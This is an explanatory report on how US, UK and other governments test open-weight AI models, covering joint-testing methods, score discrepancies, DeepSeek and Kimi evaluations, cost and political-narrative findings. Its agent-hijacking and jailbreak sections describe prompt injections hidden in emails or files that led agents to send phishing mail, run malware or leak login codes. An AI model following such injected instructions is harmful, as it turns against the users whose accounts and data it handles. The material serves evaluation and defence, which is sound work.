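|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 1 May 2026 | 30 or fewer |
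| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | UK AISI | July 2026 | 62–121 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI | 8 July 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | UK AISI | July 2026 | 15–45 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026; weights two weeks later | CAISI | After the weights came out | 14 or more |

The delay for R1 is misleading because the model came out months before the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate foreign systems. The 22 days for GLM-5.2 slightly understate the public's wait. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, the date on its cover, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the public waited at least 31 days.

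The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The fastest assessment in the table, the joint test of Kimi K3, took a week and covered only a selective set of cyber tasks. The two offices attributed this to the model's hosting setup.

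A 72-hour deadline would also force testers to work when the serving software is newest. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran on Nvidia processors as soon as it was released, but SemiAnalysis could not use DeepSeek's own version of the weights on AMD's MI355X that day. A quick test followed by a fuller one would probably serve officials better than either alone, as long as testers made clear how little the first one covered.

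Developers can help governments test a model by delaying the release of its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A government could use such a delay to test the model through the company's service, although the drawbacks of testing that way would still apply.

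### Which models get an assessment

NIST's description of CAISI's work gives no rule for choosing which models to evaluate, but CAISI's choices suggest that it looks for the strongest Chinese model available. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far, and GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it came out. CAISI could confirm this only by testing the models, so it presumably relied on developers' claims and public rankings to choose them. Selecting models this way could easily miss a small model with one dangerous speciality.

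Every open-weight model in the table is Chinese. CAISI has tested an American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, on the same capability benchmarks, but only for comparison with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40%. People also downloaded gpt-oss from Hugging Face more than 20 times as often as Kimi K2 Thinking in the month after release. By either measure, CAISI had at least as much reason to give gpt-oss its own assessment.

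In 2024 the International Network tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to compare its members' methods. Neither the US nor the UK office appears to have published an assessment devoted to an open-weight model from a European developer, such as France's Mistral.

Some of this testing may have happened in private. CAISI's agreements with American developers also cover tests after release, and most of the evaluations done under them are not public. UK AISI ran internal tests on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and has published the overall gap it measured. Its tests may have included American or European models, but companies deciding whether to use one of those models have no government report on it.

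## Do different governments get the same result from the same model?

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Their first scores differed by more than six percentage points in school mathematics and by more than nine in reading comprehension. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the exercise as a pilot for joint testing.

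### Why the pilot used an open model and easy tests

The Network did not explain why it chose an open-weight model, but the choice let all three institutes run the same weights without Meta's permission, and Meta could not update the model halfway through. The Network lists quantisation and cloud hosting among the choices that can affect a score, so the institutes could still get different results from the same weights.

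The institutes used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, and some of its questions have no answer in the passage, so it also measures how often a model makes up an answer. Only the US institute ran MMMLU, which compares a model's performance in fourteen languages.

Network members acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that strong models already score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. They accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together, not to learn anything new about Llama. An easy test is also useful for this purpose because a low score from a strong model suggests a problem with the setup.

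| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | SQuAD2.0 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after correction | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

### A six-point error in mathematics

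On GSM8K, every institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower.

The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to output parsing and token limits. A model that reasons in writing gives its answer somewhere near the end of a paragraph, and a script has to find it and compare it with the answer key. If the script expects "42" and the model writes "42 dollars", the script can mark a correct answer wrong. A low token limit can also cut the text off before the answer. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

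Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of its original errors came from the setup, not from Llama. The other two institutes' margins of error, about half a point each, cover only chance variation, not setup mistakes such as a faulty script. The UK score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, possibly because the UK used different worked examples.

Singapore could compare its results with two other sets. An office that tests a new model on its own often has only the developer's published scores for comparison, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

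### Nine points from the prompt

SQuAD2.0 gives partial credit through the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that the model gave. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "William of Normandy", a model that answers "William" has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.5. A model that answers "It was William of Normandy who led them" includes the whole reference answer, but only three of its eight words match, so its precision is 0.375, its recall is 1 and its F1 is about 0.55. A correct answer can therefore lose almost half the credit because it is written as a full sentence. The benchmark averages the scores over all its questions.

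The institutes wrote different prompts to see how much the wording mattered. The US team let the model reason before answering, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time refining them for this benchmark. The UK and Singapore teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. Because the prompts differed in several ways at once, the results can't show how much each difference contributed, but instructions about the form of the answer probably helped, given how F1 works.

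None of the three scores is wrong. The American score is closer to what Llama can do when testers work to draw out its best performance (known as elicitation), while the British score is closer to what it does when someone simply asks. For a dangerous capability, the higher score matters more because attackers also refine their prompts.

If the UK had tested another model with its own prompt and got 78, that model would look almost five points worse than Llama using the American score for Llama (82.7), but almost five points better using the UK's own score (73.3). When different bodies test two models, a gap of a few points may therefore result from differences in testing and not show which model is better. Scores are safer to compare when they come from a single office or from a shared test, such as the later UK and US assessment of Kimi K3.

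### The same model in ten languages

In the MMMLU test, Llama did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The test itself may have caused part of that gap, because the US institute gave the worked reasoning in English even when the question was in another language.

The Network's next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, focused on language. Its results came out in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 251 prompts on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual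 property. Another AI model acted as the judge, deciding whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then marked the answers themselves.

Human markers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which was which. Results in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of those in English, but they varied widely between kinds of request. Protections against jailbreaking were the weakest overall. When Japan ran the prompt-injection tests itself, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. Two governments that each tested in their own language could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the model with the larger gap resists such attacks.

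They could also disagree because of who does the marking. Japan compared the judge's labels with human ones on 400 answers from each model:

| | Answers people found unacceptable | Of these, the judge caught | Acceptable, by human marking | Acceptable, by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 81 | 41 | 80% | 90% |
| The other | 30 | 11 | 93% | 97% |

In this comparison, the judge's only mistakes were accepting answers that people had rejected, which made the models look safer. Across the exercise, disagreements most often arose over answers that opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they marked, so there might have been more disagreement if they had worked blind.

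Human markers are also inconsistent. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. French and English annotators disagreed about similar answers on disabling copyright protection, because one thought the answer was detailed enough to act on and the other did not. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, so differences between annotators could explain up to a fifth.

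Translation can also change what a prompt tests. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. One prompt on intellectual property concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that fails the test elsewhere for supplying the poem would break no law there.

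Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts with the same settings but in slightly different computing environments. This was the closest the exercise came to repeating the Llama comparison, but Vij and colleagues do not report in their main findings how much the results differed from Singapore's.

The other half of the exercise tested cybersecurity. The UK ran Mistral Large on the hacking benchmark Cybench and on a private French benchmark, with ten attempts at each task. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results and reading logs.

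### Agents make the results harder to compare

An AI agent takes many steps, so it has more chances to fail than a chat model. The Network's exercise on agents appeared on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The United States was not a named participant, although the others used a version of Cybench from CAISI.

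The fraud and leakage tests in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The language list drops Cantonese and Malay from the earlier exercise and adds Hindi. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or with a detail missing that the agent should have asked about. Singapore used simulated tools to test two unnamed models, a large closed-weight one and a smaller open-weight one.

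The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the open one about 23%. These pass rates reflect the agents' ability to use tools as well as their safety. An agent had to refuse a harmful task outright to pass it, but it could also fail a harmless task because it couldn't operate the tools. In English, such failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Incompetence can raise a safety score as well as lower it. On the leakage tasks, the open model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agent was worse at carrying out the instructions attackers had hidden in the Farsi text, not more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A government may therefore mistake a model's inability to do a task for safety.

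AI judges disagreed with human annotators more often in this exercise than in the earlier multilingual one. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the average disagreement at about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. In the multilingual exercise, the highest figure for any language was 18.9%, for Japanese. Seah and colleagues think agents' behaviour is harder for a model to judge than a conversation. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so that annotators would not copy them, which may explain part of the increase.

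Even two parts of the same report can give different scores for the same run. The Canadian section gives the closed model's English pass rate as 57.1%, while the French section gives it as 60%. The two teams may have excluded different tasks, but neither explains the difference.

### One office, one prompt, and still an uncertain gap

The cybersecurity tests covered two unnamed open-weight models, E and F. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran them on Cybench's 40 tasks and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. All three began with the same baseline settings, then changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues present the main results by model and benchmark, so readers cannot see how closely the three institutes' baseline results matched.

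With the ordinary prompt, model E solved 67.5% of its Intercode attempts and model F 56.5%, a gap of 11 points. When testers added instructions to reason in steps, E fell to 62.0% and F to 55.6%, which cut the gap to 6.4 points. A third prompt gave 62.8% and 50.8%, a gap of 12 points. Changing the prompt had no significant effect in the combined statistical analysis, so chance may explain much of this variation. Any one of these comparisons alone would make E's lead seem more precisely known than it is.

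Part of the uncertainty arises because the models are inconsistent. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and model E did the same on 39. If one office counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds and another reports the average over all ten, they can publish very different scores from the same runs.

The settings also interact. Model E got worse at high temperatures, while F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest F was stable because its other sampling settings already limited how random its choices could be. Two offices that both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore be running different tests. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both attribute the decline to F, but in the detailed analysis, E's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

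Model E hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes because the model mostly used the additional tokens to repeat itself. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could still hide the real ability of more capable models.

Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one Intercode task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and that mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. A more capable model might have worked around many of these faults, so the recorded scores may understate what the models could do.

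### What the institutes changed, and what they left untested

The clearest change after the Llama pilot was agreeing on prompts in advance. The pilot's participants had also discussed preregistration, recording the method before anyone sees a result. After the multilingual exercise, the organisers added a second AI judge and had annotators label hallucinations and inconsistent reasoning separately from safety. After the agent exercise, they advised testers to try a few settings on a handful of tasks first, to set token limits beyond the point where more tokens help, and to check that every task can be solved.

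In December 2025, CAISI hosted Network members and companies in San Diego to look for best practices in automated evaluation. NIST described the outcome as a preliminary consensus that reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks.

This is progress on method, but institutes that share a faulty script will get the same wrong score and may not notice the mistake. The Llama pilot exposed Singapore's problem because the teams had first worked separately. The later exercises mostly divided the work between members instead of having each one repeat it. A sensible compromise would be to standardise the main test but have a second institute build a small part of it from scratch.

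None of these exercises assessed the dangerous capabilities of Llama 3.1 405B. The pilot covered mathematics, reading and languages, and its organisers did not aim for safety results, so it cannot show whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. The Network similarly warned against taking the results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2 as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. It withheld the names of the models in the agent exercise, so companies cannot use those scores to choose between open-weight models.

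### Tests by other governments

Several governments besides the US and UK ran open-weight models themselves as part of these exercises. They tested models, not the developers' apps.

| Government body | Open-weight models | Test | Weights or app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B; Mistral Large and Gemma 2; one unnamed model | Mathematics and reading; safeguards in ten languages; agent safety | Model |
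| Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in Japanese and English | Model, in Japan's own test environment |
| Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2; models E and F | Safeguards in Mandarin; hacking tasks | Model |
| EU AI Office | Models E and F | Hacking tasks | Model |
| France | One unnamed model | Agent safety, with a revised prompt for the judge | Model on a system France hosted itself |
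| South Korea | Six unnamed models | Agent safety at different model sizes | Model |

France changed the judge's task. Under the original prompt, the judge had to identify what kind of request the agent had received, which the testers already knew, and then decide how the agent had behaved. France dropped the first step and had the judge also check whether the agent's tools had failed. This lets testers distinguish an agent that refused to commit fraud from one that tried but failed because its tools didn't work.

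South Korea ran each of its six models five times to see whether size affected safety. The larger versions generally passed more often, but in one model family the larger version did worse on fraud than the smaller one. The Korean team suggested that the AI judges, which did all the marking in this test, might have mislabelled some failures. It also suggested that a larger model may be better at carrying out a fraudulent request and less likely to refuse it. The team did not establish which explanation was right.

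## What did the first US evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi find?

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three open-weight models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The International Network's joint exercises were mainly about method, but here CAISI wanted conclusions about the models. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* called the comparison the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against American frontier models. In December, CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

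### Large gaps in hacking, small ones in knowledge

The December evaluation includes scores for both sets of models on eight benchmarks. The table covers six of the models and shows the percentage of tasks each one solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
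| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
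| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, on all eight benchmarks, by less than one percentage point on MMLU-Pro and by 33.5 points on Cybench. NIST wrote in its summary that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in programming and hacking, a percentage relative to the number V3.1 solved. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved more than 80% more tasks than V3.1, so the summary understates the widest gaps.

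The comparison is more favorable to V3.1 without GPT-5. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics benchmarks. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the study that people can download, on six of the eight benchmarks and lost to it only in hacking. In September 2025, a company choosing between the two to run on its own servers would have found V3.1 better at most of these tasks.

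Part of GPT-5's lead on Cybench might come from looking up answers. NIST examined transcripts of models attempting the benchmark's 40 tasks and identified three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task using a solution it had found online, and none for R1, R1-0528 or Opus 4. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so even if all three counted towards GPT-5's score in the table, they would explain at most 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead.

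DeepSeek was also improving quickly. In the seven months between R1 and V3.1, its scores on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified more than doubled. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on V3.1, which fits most of the results in the table. But Kimi scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and no higher on Cybench, so the size of the improvement in hacking depends on the benchmark. Kimi scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, higher than GPT-5, but was still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on programming and both hacking benchmarks.

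### Hijacking an agent

An AI agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers, and these may contain instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and a tester has added a line to one message telling the agent to send the word "hello" to an unfamiliar address. The agent has resisted the attack if it writes the summary and ignores the line, and it has been hijacked if it sends the greeting. The email account is simulated, so no real email is sent.

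The attack can work because the agent receives its user's request and the text of the emails as a single input, with no clear separation between instructions to obey and text only to read. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from January 2025, describes how CAISI tests for this. CAISI started with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a chat program and a bank. Each scenario combines a user's legitimate task with an attacker's malicious one. CAISI added more serious attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the agent download and run an unknown program, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a suspicious link to everyone the user is meeting.

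The hijacked DeepSeek agents did similar things in September, sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details, so CAISI presumably used a version of the same tests. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions.

The gap was also wide for individual attacks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none. V3.1 came out three months after R1-0528 and was more capable but less secure.

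The figure of 12 is less certain than the direction of the result, because it depends on which attacks the testers tried. In CAISI's January experiments, the strongest existing attack hijacked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one worked 81% of the time. Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

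A low rate for an American model may therefore mean only that nobody has yet designed an attack for it. Better attacks on the American models would also shrink the ratio. If those attacks succeeded 10% of the time, DeepSeek's rate could be at most ten times as high. A company that plans to give an agent access to its email would learn more from the success rate of each attack, since an average gives an attack that produces a stray greeting the same weight as one that steals files.

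### Jailbreaking, and who it matters to

In a jailbreak, the user is trying to misuse the model, rather than being the victim as in a hijacking. CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests on subjects such as phishing and malware. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Ticong notes that the jailbreak prompts were public, so an attacker would not have had to invent one.

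This result matters little to someone who has downloaded the weights and can remove the refusals anyway, but it matters more to a company that builds a public chatbot on DeepSeek. The chatbot's users cannot change the weights, but any of them can paste in a jailbreak found online. The company would need its own filter, since the model's trained refusals would stop very few of these attempts.

NIST reported in 2026 that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, so the weakness does not seem unavoidable in such models.

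### Scoring political narratives

CAISI also asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. In its Kimi evaluation, CAISI defined a model's score as the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points it aligns with per question. If a question has five talking points and the answer repeats one, the model scores 20% on that question, even if the rest of the answer is accurate.

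NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The underlying rates are low: Ticong gives V3.1's rate as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. On those figures, V3.1 echoed about twice as many narratives as the American models in English and at least four times as many in Chinese. iHLS, a security news site, described the behaviour as consistent across the two languages, but V3.1's rate was more than twice as high in Chinese.

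For the Kimi evaluation, CAISI expanded the set of questions and talking points and added results in Spanish and Arabic. Kimi K2 Thinking aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with September's, so Kimi's 26% does not show that it follows the party line more closely than V3.1, which scored 12% on the older set. CAISI also ran R1, R1-0528, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B on the new questions. Kimi's score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

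Other researchers reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai that also showed R1-0528 to be the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released by June 2025. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. Each model answered every question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 7,200 answers. GPT-4o scored the answers against a rubric, and human annotators also assessed them. Bias differed significantly between the two models and between languages, and R1's was substantially worse.

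CAISI calls its measure a test of censorship, but it counts agreement with talking points, so it could miss a model that refuses to answer. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Distorts Perceptions* reports that DeepSeek often said it was unable to answer when asked about remarks by the Chinese diplomat Lu Shaye that had drawn a reaction from the Baltic states. Western systems summarised both the remarks and the reaction. DeepSeek's refusals repeat no talking points, so they might score zero on CAISI's test.

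Results also depend on the questions asked. CAISI found Kimi relatively uncensored in English, but CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries, and found that the models sometimes recited China's official positions instead of answering. The two organisations also score answers differently. An answer that repeats one talking point out of ten counts as 10% in CAISI's average, but could count as a full case of party messaging for CEIAS. Both results could therefore be correct, though CEIAS's is more relevant to a newspaper that wants to use Kimi for foreign news.

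CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the narratives it found came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. A company that hosts the model privately will get them too, and may find them hard to remove. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove what it calls embedded information guidance. According to the think tank CEPA, three recent European assessments of Chinese models (this study, the Estonian one and an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome) describe controls that reach well beyond China's domestic politics.

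### How the cost finding reversed

In September 2025, CAISI reported that GPT-5-mini, an American model, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to perform at a similar level across 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI chose GPT-5-mini for the comparison because its performance was close to V3.1's. The result surprised people because DeepSeek was known for low prices, but CAISI had measured the cost of finishing a task, not the price per token. A model priced at $1 per million tokens that needs three million to finish a job costs more than one priced at $2 that needs only one million.

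By May 2026, the cost result had changed. CAISI found the new DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more.

CAISI chose the American model for this comparison by excluding any that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model CAISI could find. Of the eight capability benchmarks with scores for both models, V4 Pro was ahead on six and level on two.

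The prices help explain why the result varied between benchmarks.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the server has recently processed | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

In a long agent task, a model might write 100,000 tokens, read 300,000 new ones and reread 14.7 million stored on the server. At these prices, that would cost about $1.08 with V4 Pro and $1.78 with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a 100,000-token document once and writing a 1,000-token summary would cost about 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Neither model is therefore cheaper for every customer, although these figures assume that both use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do.

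The cost figures from the two evaluations are not directly comparable. Both models had changed by 2026, and CAISI used fewer benchmarks and published a range instead of an average. The 2026 figures also cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failures. CAISI excluded PortBench because its method could not yet handle the benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. Even so, a buyer who relied on the 2025 finding in May 2026 would probably have made the wrong choice. Neither finding applies directly to someone who runs the weights on their own processors.

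### "American AI dominates"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 report showed clearly that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That reasonably describes the hacking results when DeepSeek is compared with GPT-5, but not the knowledge benchmarks, where the models were almost level, or the comparison with gpt-oss, which DeepSeek mostly won. CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI as saying that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model", and as acknowledging that the measurements have "methodological limitations".

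Lutnick also said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results support caution about giving a DeepSeek agent access to email or files. But every foreign model in the study came from one Chinese company, so the study provides no evidence about models from other countries, such as France.

The sharpest published criticism came from Hartford, who develops uncensored models and so has a stake in the argument. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Some of his objections are wrong. He wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open. He also wrote that the cost finding came without a methodology, but Daily Security Review notes that CAISI explained in the report how it paired the models and acknowledged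 the limits of the comparison.

He also objected to the private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce the results. That is a real drawback of keeping tests secret, but the main finding does not depend on private tests, since the gaps also appear on Cybench, CVE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, which are all public.

His complaint about political framing is stronger. CAISI counted how often models repeated Chinese government narratives but did not test whether American models repeat American ones, so its results cannot show which country's models are more politically biased overall. The Action Plan had told CAISI to look for Chinese influence, which explains the choice, but the test is still unbalanced. However, CAISI later published a cost comparison that favoured DeepSeek, which it would have had little reason to do if its only aim were to discourage the use of Chinese models.

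Hartford also accused NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app and its weights. He pointed out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. CAISI's findings are about how the models behave, and they also apply to a privately run copy. But politicians used them in a debate that is largely about the app. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would bring more support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The case for keeping the app off officials' phones depends mostly on where the data goes, which CAISI did not test.

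The main problem with the security comparison is that CAISI tested DeepSeek without a filter, while the services that offer GPT-5 and Opus 4 can include one, which may have helped keep the American figure down to 8%. The comparison still helps a company choosing between a hosted American model and an unfiltered copy of DeepSeek, because those are the products it would get. It is less useful for judging how well each developer trained its model. The results for gpt-oss help with that because its weights can also be downloaded, but the headline figure averages the American models together. Hartford claims that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak but gives no measurements. Ticong reports a range of 5–12% for the American models in CAISI's test. If that range includes gpt-oss, it would contradict Hartford's claim for this jailbreaking technique.

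He also advises companies to run any open model with a separate guard model, such as LlamaGuard or Qwen3Guard, which screens requests and answers. CAISI could test DeepSeek with and without a guard model, so that companies would know how much of the gap they could close by adding one.

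## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. In July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2. Testers estimate the lag by combining a model's benchmark scores into a single score and matching that score to a date, and much of the disagreement comes from how they do this.

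CAISI's figures compare Chinese AI models with American ones. Because the Chinese models it tests are open-weight and the leading American models are closed, the figures can also serve as estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

### One ability score from many tests

A table of scores does not always give a single ranking of models, because one model may lead in mathematics and trail in hacking, and an old model may never have been run on the newest tests. CAISI combines the results with a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT uses students' answers to a set of questions to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

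It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which the probability that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 88% if its ability is two units higher and falls to 12% if it is two units lower.

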